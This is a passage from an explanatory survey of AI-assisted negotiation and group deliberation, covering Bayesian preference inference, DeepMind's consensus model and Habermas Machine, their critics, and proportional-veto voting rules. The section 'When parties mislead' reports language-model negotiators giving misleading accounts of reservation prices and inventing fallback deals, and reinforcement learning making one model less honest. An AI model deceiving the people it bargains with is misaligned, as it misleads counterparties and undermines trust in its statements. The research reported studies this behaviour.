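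*Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) keeps the scores but changes five of the six thresholds. It raises the Department of Tourism's from 65 to 70, the cities' from 31 to 50 and the mayor's from 30 to 55, and lowers SportCo's from 55 to 53 and the League's from 50 to 45. These changes give a much lower count, with 21 deals that pass, three of which satisfy everyone.

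Deals 1 and 2 in the table are among the three. Deal 2 gives the cities exactly 50 points, so it qualifies only if reaching the threshold is enough. Konishi and colleagues' formal definition requires a party to exceed its threshold, so only Deal 1 would satisfy all six parties under it.

### Updating on offers and remarks

Konishi and colleagues used this harder version to test a more explicit way of inferring preferences. An agent assigns a probability to each of several hypotheses about what another party wants. After every offer or remark, it raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted it well and lowers the probability of the others. Researchers had already used this method, called Bayesian updating, to learn preferences from offers, and Konishi and colleagues extended it to remarks.

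A hypothesis has two components. The first is a set of weights for how much the party cares about each issue, and the second describes how much it likes each option within an issue. Konishi and colleagues considered all 120 possible orders of importance for the five issues and 720 patterns of liking for the options. A hypothesis gives any deal an estimated utility, which is the sum over the issues of the weight times the value of the chosen option:

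Û = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + w₄v₄ + w₅v₅

To learn from an offer, the method assumes that a party asks for a lot at first and gradually accepts less. At any point it has a target utility, u′, and its offers should be worth about that much to it. An offer is therefore more likely under a hypothesis whose estimated utility is close to the target:

P(offer | hypothesis) ∝ exp(−(Û − u′)² / 2σ²)

Here σ (sigma) sets how far offers may fall from the target, so a smaller σ makes each offer stronger evidence.

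A language model reads the conversation and turns each party's remarks into signals. A signal has a target, such as the jobs issue or one of its options, and a stance, either "prefer" or "oppose". A signal can also compare two issues or two options. If the union's agent says that local jobs matter most to its members, the model might record a "prefer" signal for the jobs issue.

The method then needs the probability that a party would make such a remark under each hypothesis. It takes this from Luce's choice rule, under which the chance of picking something is its share of the total weight:

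P(remark favours issue x | hypothesis) = wₓ / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ + w₅)

A party that puts 60 per cent of its weight on jobs should therefore favour jobs in 60 per cent of such remarks. Finally, the method multiplies the two likelihoods by the previous probability of each hypothesis and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P(hypothesis | offer, remark) ∝ P(offer | hypothesis) × P(remark | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis)

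Suppose SportCo's agent has just two hypotheses about the mayor and considers them equally likely. Jobs have a weight of 0.6 in one and 0.2 in the other. The mayor speaks in favour of jobs and then makes an offer. The target utility is 0.8 and σ is 0.2.

| Step | Jobs weight 0.6 | Jobs weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Likelihood of the remark | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Probability after the remark | 0.75 | 0.25 |
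| Estimated utility of the offer | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Likelihood of the offer (unscaled) | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| Probability after the offer | 0.89 | 0.11 |

The remark is three times as likely under the first hypothesis, so the odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1. The offer is about 2.7 times as likely under the first hypothesis, because 0.7 is closer to the target of 0.8 than 0.5 is. That raises the odds to about 8:1, or a probability of 0.89.

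The effect of an offer depends heavily on σ. Konishi and colleagues set σ to 1.0 in their experiments. With that value on the 0 to 1 scale used here, the same offer would move the probability only from 0.75 to about 0.76, and a single remark would change it far more than a single offer.

### Results with GPT-4.1

Konishi and colleagues compared the full method with a version that learned only from offers, with plain prompting, and with asking GPT-4.1 to guess the other parties' scores directly. They ran 500 negotiations with each method, using GPT-4.1 throughout. In the results below, all six agents used the same method. The last column shows how often at least one passing deal came up at any point.

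| Method | All six agreed (%) | Final deal passed (%) | Passing deal proposed at some point (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers and remarks | 62 | 89 | 98 |
| Offers only | 56 | 92 | 99 |
| Plain prompting | 37 | 76 | 97 |
| Direct guesses of scores | 32 | 69 | 93 |

Keeping track of probabilities clearly helped. Using offers alone raised full agreement from 37 per cent with plain prompting to 56 per cent. Adding remarks raised it by another 6 points, about twice the standard error with this many runs, but the share of final deals that passed fell by 3 points. When only SportCo estimated preferences, remarks made almost no difference to full agreement (46 per cent against 45), and the share of final deals that passed was 4 points lower with them.

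With plain prompting, the agents proposed a passing deal at some point in 97 per cent of negotiations, but the final deal passed in only 76 per cent. When a passing deal was lost, SportCo had either failed to recognise it or moved on to something worse. Better estimates of what the other parties want should help SportCo avoid this.

The researchers also measured the mean squared error between SportCo's estimates and the true scores. Lower values are better, and large mistakes count heavily.

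| Party | Offers and remarks | Offers only | Direct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor | 159 | 112 | 167 |
| Other Cities | 217 | 232 | 238 |
| Labour Union | 120 | 155 | 185 |
| Department of Tourism | 99 | 120 | 96 |
| Environmental League | 201 | 324 | 129 |
| Average | 159 | 189 | 163 |

An average of 159 corresponds to a typical error of about 13 points on the score for one option, which is large because many options are worth less than that. Remarks helped most with the League and made the estimates for the mayor worse. Direct guesses were best for the League, probably because its preferences are clear from its name. The League also gives no points to three of the issues, so a strict order of importance describes its preferences badly.

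These errors don't explain the agreement rates well. Direct guesses were almost as accurate on average as the full method but led to full agreement about half as often. The offers-only method had the largest average error but the second-highest agreement rate. Konishi and colleagues suggest that the full method did better because its errors were more even across the parties, although its error for the League was still twice that for the Department of Tourism. Another possible explanation is that squared error is the wrong measure, because SportCo mainly needs to know which of two deals a party would prefer and whether it would accept either. An estimate can get every score wrong by 10 points and still rank the deals correctly.

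It is also unclear how much of the improvement attributed to remarks came from them. The signal-extraction prompt includes the rules of the game and tells the model to infer a party's preferences from those rules even when the party hasn't mentioned them. It also requires at least one signal for every party. Some signals may therefore be guesses like those that García and colleagues' lone SportCo made without any discussion. Konishi and colleagues did not test a version without discussion, which would have helped to separate the effect of the remarks from the effect of such guesses.

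The method doesn't estimate thresholds either, so SportCo might correctly infer that a deal is worth 47 points to the League and still not know whether the League would accept it.

Even a correct estimate is useful only if the agent uses it well. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) had two agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date and warranty. In some runs, one or both agents received a ranked summary of the other's priorities. The agents, played by Qwen3-235B, identified those priorities early in their private reasoning. But when only the seller had the information, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither had it. The seller tended to concede on the buyer's priorities without asking for enough in return.

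An accommodating seller may be a good thing for anyone who wants a fair compromise. When both sides had the information, combined utility rose only from 1.10 to 1.15 out of a nominal maximum of 2. The final terms depended much more on the first price mentioned than on what the two sides valued. Requiring the agents to write down what they would give and ask for before each offer didn't make the final deals more efficient.

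### When parties mislead

Konishi and colleagues assume that remarks are broadly truthful. This suits agents told to compromise, but a party that knows how the method works has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the mayor's true weight on jobs in the worked example is 0.2, but the mayor praises jobs three times. Each remark triples the odds of the wrong hypothesis, raising its probability from 50 to 96 per cent. If the mayor then makes three offers that each favour the true hypothesis as strongly as the offer in the example favoured the wrong one, the wrong hypothesis still has a probability of 57 per cent.

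People can also exaggerate by faking a concession. Dan, who would rather clean the kitchen, could pretend to want the bathroom and then give it up in return for an extra night with guests. Ruth would be giving him the extra night for taking the job he already wanted. The same trick could fool a mediator who has to infer what people privately want.

Konishi and colleagues suggest adding a reliability score that gives less weight to a party's remarks when they don't match its offers. This would detect the mayor's exaggeration only if the mayor's offers were honest. A patient bluffer could make offers that match the exaggeration, and a greedy party that refuses to lower its demands would violate the method's assumption about how offers change over time.

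Language models can mislead each other in negotiations without being trained to. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had pairs of agents haggle over goods such as rice and soap. Each agent had a reservation price, the most the buyer would pay or the least the seller would accept. In some runs, they gave one agent both prices and the other only its own price and a range for its opponent's. In one such run, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller with a minimum of $1.29 called $1.95 a "fair price".

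GPT-5.2 rated how honest the better-informed agent was about its reservation price, on a scale where 0 is an outright lie, 1 is misleading but technically true, and 4 is fully candid. All five models tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. Their opponents were somewhat inclined to believe them.

The misleading claims brought no advantage. The better-informed agent got only 28 to 42 per cent of the surplus, the gap between the two agents' reservation prices, which they divide when they trade. Agents that didn't know the other side's reservation price opened with aggressive offers, about two-thirds of which were beyond that price. The better-informed agents made milder opening offers and conceded more.

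Training can make this behaviour more effective. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen3-8B for its profits, it bargained better but less honestly. Training the buyer and seller together made them bargain aggressively, which favoured the seller and left the two with less in total than the untrained agents. Rewarding an agent only for its own side's gains may therefore make its remarks less useful to anyone trying to work out a compromise.

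Parties can also make false claims about their fallbacks. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that some models, most often GPT-o4-mini, invented alternatives to a deal. It also found that active listening and sympathetic questions made up 30 per cent of the strategies people used, but less than 5 per cent of those any model used. Questions won't stop a determined bluffer, but they can bring out interests that a party had no reason to hide and hadn't thought to mention.

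Better inference can also only achieve so much in theory. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each know only their own reservation price. They proved that, in general, no set of rules can guarantee every worthwhile trade if both sides must take part willingly, have no reason to lie, and receive no outside subsidy. A mediator can design rules that make honesty more attractive, but some deals that would benefit both sides may still fail.

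## Training a model to write statements that groups endorse

People discussing a political question have no assigned scores, unlike players in the sports park game, so the best check on a model's guesses about their preferences is whether they accept what it proposes. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind trained two systems on this kind of feedback, a consensus model in 2022 and the Habermas Machine in 2024. Each reads a group's opinions and writes a short statement for all the members to endorse. Endorsing a statement doesn't commit anyone to anything, so this is easier than getting Ruth and Dan to accept house rules.

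### How the 2022 model worked

Bakker and colleagues wrote 152 questions about British politics, and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, generated 3,500 more in the same style. The researchers then removed questions that made no sense, rested on false assumptions or seemed likely to provoke extremist or discriminatory remarks. That left 2,922 questions, such as whether to lower speed limits or tax junk food. They set aside 302 to test the model on unfamiliar topics.

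They recruited 3,211 people in the UK and put them in groups of four or five. A typical round had six steps:

1. Each person rates a one-line position, such as "We should lower the speed limit on roads", and has five minutes to write an opinion.
2. Chinchilla reads the question and the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
3. A reward model reads one person's opinion and one candidate, and predicts how much that person would agree with it. For a group of five, it makes 80 of these predictions.
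4. A welfare function combines the predictions for each candidate into a group score. The main version takes the average.
5. The group sees the candidate with the highest score, along with others for comparison. Everyone rates each statement from 1 to 7 for agreement and for quality.
6. The researchers use the ratings to train both models again.

They stopped after two cycles because data collection was expensive and the second cycle had brought only a small improvement.

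Chinchilla learned to imitate statements that people had rated highly for quality, whatever position the statements took, so that it would keep offering a range of positions. The reward model learned from the agreement ratings instead. If a person rated one statement more than a point above another, the reward model was trained to score the first higher when given that person's opinion. It can therefore predict that Ruth and Dan will prefer different statements, which a reward model that pools everyone's comparisons cannot do.

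One group of four discussed whether to ban smoking in the home. Person 3 wanted smoking banned everywhere, and the others opposed a ban in the home. The table shows how the group rated statements from the full system and from two simpler versions.

| Version | Statement | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Ban it in public places but not at home | 5 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 5.5 |
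| Trained, but no selection | Ban it at home if children are present | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Prompted with examples | Ban it at home | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3.5 |

The full system's statement was the most popular, but it was hardly a compromise. It matched the majority's view on the home, and its concession to Person 3 was a ban in public places, which the question didn't cover.

### What the 2022 model achieved

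People preferred the full system's statements to those of the prompted versions more than 70 per cent of the time. In another experiment, participants rated three of its statements alongside the opinions of the three other people in their group. They preferred their favourite statement to their favourite opinion 65 per cent of the time, or about 60 per cent on unfamiliar topics. This comparison favours the model, because people had written their opinions to say what they thought, not to win over the group.

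In about half of the rounds, at least one member started on the opposite side of the question from the rest. The full system produced a statement with unanimous support in 40.8 per cent of these divisive rounds, meaning that everyone who took a side at least somewhat agreed with it. The other versions did so in 32 to 34 per cent, including the one given only a prompt with no examples. Most of the agreement therefore came from asking a large language model for a consensus statement, and the training and selection added seven to nine percentage points.

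To test whether the statements reflected the particular group, Bakker and colleagues silently left some members' opinions out of the model's input. Those members' agreement was 0.47 points lower on the seven-point scale than that of members whose opinions were included (95 per cent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73), though their ratings of quality were about the same. The model therefore did use what people wrote. But half a point is a modest difference, so much of the statements' appeal must have come from content that suited even people whose opinions it hadn't read.

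A statement can also read like a consensus while giving only one person's view. Bakker and colleagues include a randomly chosen example on whether the government should subsidise house prices. The full system's statement begins with "We believe" and then repeats one participant's opinion almost word for word, including a first-person singular sentence about not wanting "a handout to the idle". The statement omits the objection of another group member, who had opposed any subsidy.

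### Why changing the welfare function made no difference

The system can use any of the welfare functions from the first section, so its developers could have made it favour the average member or the unhappiest one. Bakker and colleagues tested this by selecting statements with the mean, the product or the minimum, and then calculating all three from people's actual ratings. No rule reliably selected the statements that scored highest on its own measure. Statements selected by the mean even had a higher minimum than those selected by the minimum, and this was the only difference distinguishable from chance.

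Bakker and colleagues suggest that selecting by the mean already helps the least satisfied members, and that all three rules therefore lead to similar results. In the smoking example, the full system's statement has the highest mean, product and minimum of the three statements, so every rule would choose it. The rules chose different winners among plans X, Y and Z for the shared flat because the scores were made up to produce that result. They may rarely do so among sixteen statements that one model writes from the same few opinions, especially when half the questions don't divide the group.

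A difference between selection rules would also have been hard to detect. Selecting the best of 16 statements by the mean beat a single unselected statement only about 60 per cent of the time, and the difference between two sensible selection rules would probably be smaller.

The reward model's errors may have been a further obstacle. The minimum depends only on the lowest prediction, so an error in that prediction can change the choice. The mean is more robust because errors for different people partly cancel out.

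The training also doesn't make different people's scores comparable, because it compares two statements for the same person and so fixes only the differences between that person's scores. Suppose the reward model gives statement A a score of 3 for Ruth and 1 for Lena, and statement B a score of 2 for Ruth and 4 for Lena. B has the higher mean and the higher minimum. If the model added 5 to both of Lena's scores, it would fit the training data equally well and B would still have the higher mean, but A would now have the higher minimum. This could explain why choosing statements by their minimum score did badly even when judged by the minimum.

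The null result is therefore only weak evidence that the choice of rule doesn't matter. It shows that changing the rule alone won't protect the least satisfied group member if the candidate statements are too similar or the predictions too rough.

### What the Habermas Machine added

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented the second system in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in *Science* in October 2024. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, a leading theorist of public debate, and compared it to a "caucus mediator", who meets each party in private before proposing something that all of them might accept.

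The machine still generates 16 candidate statements and predicts each person's reaction to them, but it replaces the welfare function with a voting rule. It ranks the candidates for each person by predicted score, then combines the rankings using the Schulze method, which the next section examines. One advantage of this method is that nearly identical statements don't split the vote.

Rankings also avoid the problem with Lena's scores, because adding 5 to all of them leaves their order unchanged. Tessler, Evans and colleagues, who developed the system, give a related reason for using rankings in a later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026). They question the assumption that scores are comparable and add that welfare functions may reward people who exaggerate. But rankings, like pairwise comparisons, don't record how much anyone cares.

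The machine repeats its simulated election several times and shows the group the winning statements. The members then rank these in a second election, with real votes, to choose the group's statement.

The other addition is a round of criticism, in which each member privately writes a critique of the winning statement. The machine uses the critiques, the original opinions and the statement to produce revised versions, which the group ranks in the same way. Finally, everyone chooses between the initial statement and the winning revision. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

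Across three sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have preferred it only because it came later and they had put work into it. Tessler and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, with 245 people, in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine used them for only some of the statements. The groups ranked those statements higher than the others, even after an adjustment for length.

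The researchers collected opinions, critiques and ratings from 2,473 people for training. The model that writes the statements is again the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, and the reward model is a 1.4-billion-parameter version of it. In 2024 this system did better than a prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model, which suggests that training on people's rankings was worthwhile. Language models have improved so much since then that the result might be different today.

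### The comparison with human mediators

To see how hard the task is, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. The mediators received training and earned a bonus for every statement that their group preferred to the machine's. Nobody wrote critiques, so the experiment compared only first drafts. The groups preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 per cent of the time.

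The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the human mediators' averaged 105, and people tended to favour longer statements. Participants still agreed more with the machine's statements after the analysis adjusted for length. But the mediators were ordinary participants with brief training, and they couldn't ask anyone questions. A professional mediator who could talk to the parties would be a much stronger baseline.

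A further 155 people, who hadn't joined the discussions, rated the statements. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, better at capturing the majority's view and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. The paper's summary also lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages, but these raters saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

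### How people's opinions moved

Group members also rated a one-line position on each question before and after the session. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentage on one side and the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60 and one split three to two scores 20.

This measure rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person moving from the smaller side to the larger adds 40 points, so the rise equals roughly one such move for every five discussions. In the first of the three sets of groups, the share of discussions in which everyone was on the same side grew from 23 to 39 per cent. People said that their view had moved closer to the group's in 30 per cent of rounds and that it hadn't changed in 60 per cent.

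A control experiment tested whether people converge just from learning what the others think. Its 372 participants read and rated each other's opinions without any group statement, and agreement did not rise. However, they also wrote no critiques, so they did less work on each question. In an exploratory analysis of the human mediator experiment, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in rounds that the human mediator won. The effect may therefore come from working on a shared statement, whether a person or a model drafts it.

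The researchers also held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, social class and region. It met for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions, without the expert evidence that such assemblies usually hear. Opinion moved in the same direction across groups on five of the questions.

| Position | Agreed before (%) | Agreed after (%) |
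|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60 | 75 |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39 | 51 |
| Encourage national pride | 42 | 57 |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77 | 85 |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75 | 80 |

The evidence was stronger for the first two shifts than for the other three. Views on Brexit did not move at all.

Shifts like these could mean that people reasoned their way to similar conclusions, or that the machine's statements influenced them. Tessler and colleagues checked whether people moved further towards "agree" when the machine's statements were closer to that position, and found no significant relationship. The shifts towards both easier asylum and more national pride also don't fit a simple political bias. But every group in the assembly used the machine, so the study had no comparison group to show how opinions would have changed without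 it.

### Majority and minority views

A system that looks for wide support could just repeat the majority's view. To test this, Tessler and colleagues used a program that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. For each question, they drew a line between the numbers for "Yes, I agree" and for "No, I disagree", and measured where each opinion and each group statement fell along it. They then estimated how much weight the statement gave to the minority's opinions.

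On average, the minority made up 29 per cent of a group. The initial statements weighted its opinions in proportion, at 0.29, and the revised statements weighted them at 0.36. If a policy's supporters were all at 1 on the line and the opposing minority were all at 0, the statement would have moved from 0.71 to 0.64. Tessler and colleagues think that the first statement leans towards the majority, the minority objects in its critiques, and the revision takes those objections into account.

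This evidence is encouraging but rough. The positions of people's written opinions on the line explained only 41 per cent of the variation in their ratings of the question. A statement's position also shows only which side it leans towards, not whether it includes the minority's reasons. And because 0.36 is an average weight, the minority may have had no weight in some groups.

The revised statements moved towards the minority, but people on balance moved towards the majority. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. The researchers found no link between this drift and how often people had seen statements that favoured the majority.

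### Is agreement the right goal?

Several critics accept these results but object to the machine's purpose. Wichers, in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, points out that the developers built it to bring people to agreement and then counted agreement as success. Wichers draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some values, such as liberty and equality, conflict permanently. On this view, democracy should let the losing side keep its standing and try again later. When developers optimise a system for consensus, they choose agreement as the goal without giving the people who use it a say.

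This complaint is partly justified by the design, because the machine always returns a winning statement, even if half the group dislikes it, and members can't vote for having no joint statement. Adding that option to the ballot would be easy and would give a more accurate measure of success, since people who prefer one statement to another may not want either to represent them.

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, adds that the system reduces people to supplying opinions and rating texts, alone and in private. They don't choose what to discuss either. For the 2024 study, the researchers wrote 175 questions, used Chinchilla to generate 10,000 from them, and cut these to about 5,500, partly to avoid provoking offensive remarks. That precaution is reasonable in an experiment with strangers, but it means that the results leave out some of the most bitter disagreements, although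 the citizens' assembly did discuss immigration and Brexit.

The name "Habermas Machine" has also drawn criticism. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions what kind of agreement such a machine produces. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, takes Volpe's point to be that Habermas did not think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, object that for Habermas deliberation happens between people, who change their attitudes as they try to justify themselves to one another. Users of the Habermas Machine never address each other. None of its experiments compared it with a live discussion, so they can't show whether people lose anything by not talking to each other directly.

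Revel and Pénigaud also doubt that a group has a single will for a machine to find. In their example, four of seven voters rank three options a, b, c, two rank them b, c, a, and one ranks them c, b, a. Option a wins if only first places count. If a first place earns two points and a second place one, b wins by nine points to eight. Both methods are defensible, so the result depends partly on who chose the method. They conclude that people should treat the output of such systems as a compass that suggests directions, never as a binding decision.

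People may treat it as more than that. Wichers quotes the philosopher Henrik Skaug Sætra, who warned that people may examine the machine's statements less critically if they regard them as neutral. The worry has some basis, since the outside raters did find the machine's statements less influenced by the writer's opinion than the human ones. Oleart and Palomo (2025) reject the whole approach in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*. They want democracy to rely on mass politics and collective organisations, and think technical fixes for small assemblies distract from this, so improving the machine would not answer their objection.

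### The developers' reply

In their 2026 discussion, Tessler and colleagues define the goal more loosely than the critics do. They use "common ground" to mean claims that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing them deeply. A statement could record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which would give the group an agenda for its next meeting. They also say the system isn't meant to produce binding policies by itself, and that people should be free to criticise, change or reject what it proposes.

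This answers the objection to handing decisions to a machine, and the developers largely agree with Revel and Pénigaud on that point. It is less convincing as an account of the experiments, in which people rated whether they personally agreed with a statement and the machine learned to produce statements that scored well. A clear description of a disagreement might score well too, but the researchers didn't test how often the machine wrote one or whether it helped a group decide anything.

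Most of the 2026 discussion concerns the political scientist James Fishkin's observation that democratic procedures struggle to combine wide participation, equal influence and careful deliberation. An election gives everyone an equal vote but requires little thought. Citizens' assemblies encourage more thought, but only a few people can take part.

On equality, Tessler and colleagues argue that a separate voting step makes the system easier to inspect than a chatbot that simply writes a summary. Developers can see the voting rule and could change it to give minorities more influence. But a fair rule is of little use if the reward model predicts people's rankings wrongly, and it may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain their views. The researchers suggest showing people their predicted rankings so that they can correct them. They also acknowledge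 that the system doesn't ensure a varied set of candidate statements, so there may be none that represents a minority's views.

Zaghouani proposes giving participants more control over the text. Each clause would link to the contributions behind it, each statement would list the conflicts it leaves unresolved, and participants could challenge at least three clauses a round. That would have exposed the copied opinion on house prices. However, the proposal is only a design, and the links might be unreliable because a clause can resemble someone's opinion without having come from it.

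The case for wider participation is mostly a prediction, since the experiments never included more than five people per discussion. Tessler and colleagues warn that statements generated to win the approval of a very large group might be short and bland.

The developers also acknowledge that the machine doesn't check facts, so a group with mistaken beliefs may get a mistaken statement. They propose adding expert evidence or an AI assistant that answers questions. They also note that private mediation spares people the pressure to conform but gives them no chance to build trust or empathy. That may matter little for agreeing on a text, but a great deal when people have to carry it out, as Ruth and Dan would while living together under their house rules.

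Finally, the machine relies on people writing what they think. The participants had no reason to do otherwise, because nothing depended on the result. If a statement were going to influence a real policy, someone who mildly opposed it could write a furious opinion, or save a strong objection for the critique round, where minority views seem to gain weight. Rankings limit what people can gain by exaggerating how much they care, but people can still misrepresent what they want. Tessler and colleagues say they can't yet predict how such tactics would affect the results, and they leave open whether people would take part in good faith if the political stakes were real.

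## Protecting minority views when a statement is chosen

The Habermas Machine chooses a statement using the Schulze method, which compares the drafts two at a time. A draft that beats every other draft wins. Sometimes the majorities form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The method then compares chains of victories, measuring each chain's strength by its narrowest win.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) objects that the Schulze method is majoritarian, because even a slight majority can override everyone else. Suppose three people rank three statements in the order A, C, B, and two people rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so the method selects A, even though two of the five people rank A last and nobody ranks C last.

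It is strange to call A common ground when two members of the group don't prefer it. A could still be the right choice for a decision, since most of the group prefers it and the other two may hardly mind.

Minority opinions influenced the machine's statements in Tessler and colleagues' experiments. Chooi and colleagues reply that this result is an average over many groups, so it does not guarantee that the minority in any particular group will have influence.

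### A veto in proportion to size

In place of the Schulze method's majority test, they propose a condition that the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981, the proportional veto core. A set of people can block a statement if they all prefer enough of the alternatives to it. The smaller the set, the more alternatives its members must agree on:

share of people in the set + share of statements they all prefer > 100 per cent

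A statement is in the core if no set of people can block it. In the example, only C passes.

| Statement | Strongest objectors | Share of people (%) | Share of statements they prefer (%) | Sum (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The two who rank it last | 40 | 67 | 107 |
| B | The three who rank it last | 60 | 67 | 127 |
| C | The three who prefer A | 60 | 33 | 93 |

With 16 drafts and five people, one person could block their three least favourite drafts, and two people with the same ranking could block six.

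The veto is cruder when there are few options. Lena is one of three roommates (33 per cent) and prefers two of the three plans (67 per cent) to X, which she scored 1 out of 10. She can't block X because the two percentages add up to exactly 100, and a veto requires more than 100.

A language model can write an unlimited number of statements, so Chooi and colleagues weight statements by how often the model would produce them. They imagine a model that writes a neutral summary 99 times in 100 and otherwise insults a minority. If a slight majority likes the insult, it beats every neutral summary and wins under the Schulze method. Under the veto condition, any people who together make up more than 1 per cent of the group can block it.

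In this example, one of the Schulze method's advantages also becomes a disadvantage. Near-identical drafts don't split the vote, so 99 acceptable drafts count for no more than one. Chooi and colleagues add that the method is only certain to prevent vote-splitting when everybody treats the drafts as exact duplicates.

The weakness of Chooi and colleagues' own condition is that it gives a lot of power to whoever sets up the model. Suppose the model in the five-person example wrote A 80 per cent of the time, and B and C 10 per cent each. The two people who dislike A would now prefer only 20 per cent of the statements to it, but they need 60 per cent to block it. A would pass, and the other three could block C. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of statements must be broadly acceptable to the voters. Among other options, they suggest picking a voter at random and having the model write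 from that person's point of view, so that each view appears about as often as people hold it.

### Searching an unlimited set of statements

Their search algorithm is short:

1. Have the model write a large number of statements.
2. Pick a person at random and remove the statement that person likes least among those left.
3. Repeat the second step until one statement remains.

Suppose the model writes A, B and C equally often. If the algorithm draws one copy of each, it needs only two vetoes, and the winner depends heavily on whom it picks at random. C wins 48 per cent of the time, A 36 per cent and B 16 per cent.

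With 3,000 statements, about 1,000 of each, the result is much more reliable. The people who prefer A veto the copies of B, and the others veto the copies of A. The larger side finishes first and starts vetoing C, but about 500 copies of C remain when the last copy of A is gone. The majority has used most of its vetoes on the statement it likes least, so it can't also remove every copy of C, the compromise.

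The guarantee includes a tolerance, ε (epsilon), so a set of people can block a statement only if their sum exceeds 100 per cent plus ε. Some tolerance is necessary because, with unlimited statements, there might always be another that everyone likes slightly better. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, the formula requires about 10,800 statements for a 95 per cent chance of success, but even A, at 107 per cent, would be acceptable. A tolerance of 5 points would rule A out but require about 48,000 statements.

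These numbers don't depend on the size of the population, so a sample of the same size would work for a town or a country. No method could reduce them much, because Chooi and colleagues prove that the number of statements needed grows with 1/ε². Writing an acceptable statement is far easier than recognising one. At a tolerance of 10 points, a set of 30 statements has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that passes.

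No participant will read 10,000 statements to find the worst one, so in practice a model would have to predict most of the vetoes. The guarantee would then cover the predicted preferences instead of the real ones.

The experiments suggest that much smaller samples can work. For each of six political topics, GPT-5 mini simulated 100 people with varied backgrounds, wrote a statement for each, and ranked all 100 statements from each person's point of view. The voting rules used only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements. Chooi and colleagues calculated the smallest tolerance at which each rule's choice would pass when tested against all 100 voters and all 100 statements. The table gives the average of this tolerance, in percentage points, for the three most divisive topics, and lower is better.

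| Rule | Abortion | Electoral College | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional veto | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Borda (points for each place in a ranking) | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Schulze | 1.08 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Random choice | 6.09 | 1.08 | 0.82 |
| Most first places | 8.65 | 4.60 | 1.58 |

The veto rule did best, as expected on its own measure. The Schulze method's scores are many times higher but still small. On abortion, its choices missed the condition by about 1 point on average, compared with nearly 7 for statement A in the five-person example. The Schulze method therefore allows a majority to ignore a large minority, but this seldom happened to that extent with these simulated voters and a varied set of statements. The Borda rule came second, although it would also have picked A in the example.

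Chooi and colleagues also had a GPT model write new common-ground statements. Its statements on abortion scored 0.3 when the voters were politically mixed and the model had descriptions of 20 of them. When all the voters were conservative, its statements scored 10.7, or 27.8 if the model knew only the topic. A random choice from the conservatives' own statements scored 17.5, and the veto rule scored 0.13.

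The model did worst on abortion and much better than chance on healthcare. A model that writes for an imagined average public can still be badly wrong about an actual group. A group of conservatives would be wise to check a model's proposed common ground against statements from the group's own members.

### Building fairness into the writing

A voting rule can only choose among the statements it receives. Blair and Larson (2025) argue in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* that this gives the model writing the statements a hidden influence over the outcome, and they apply a fairness rule while the model is still writing.

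A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and gives every possible next token a probability. Blair and Larson prompt a copy of the model with each person's opinion. They treat the probability that this copy gives to a text as a measure of how well the text suits that person. Suppose a draft of the house rules begins "Friends may visit", and the copies for Ruth and Dan give these invented probabilities to three ways of continuing:

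| Continuation | Ruth | Dan | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every night | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| once a week | 0.60 | 0.05 | **0.33** | 0.05 |
| until nine o'clock | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.23 | **0.20** |

"Once a week" has the highest average probability, but Dan's copy gives it a very low one. Blair and Larson use the maximin rule, so they would continue with "until nine o'clock" instead.

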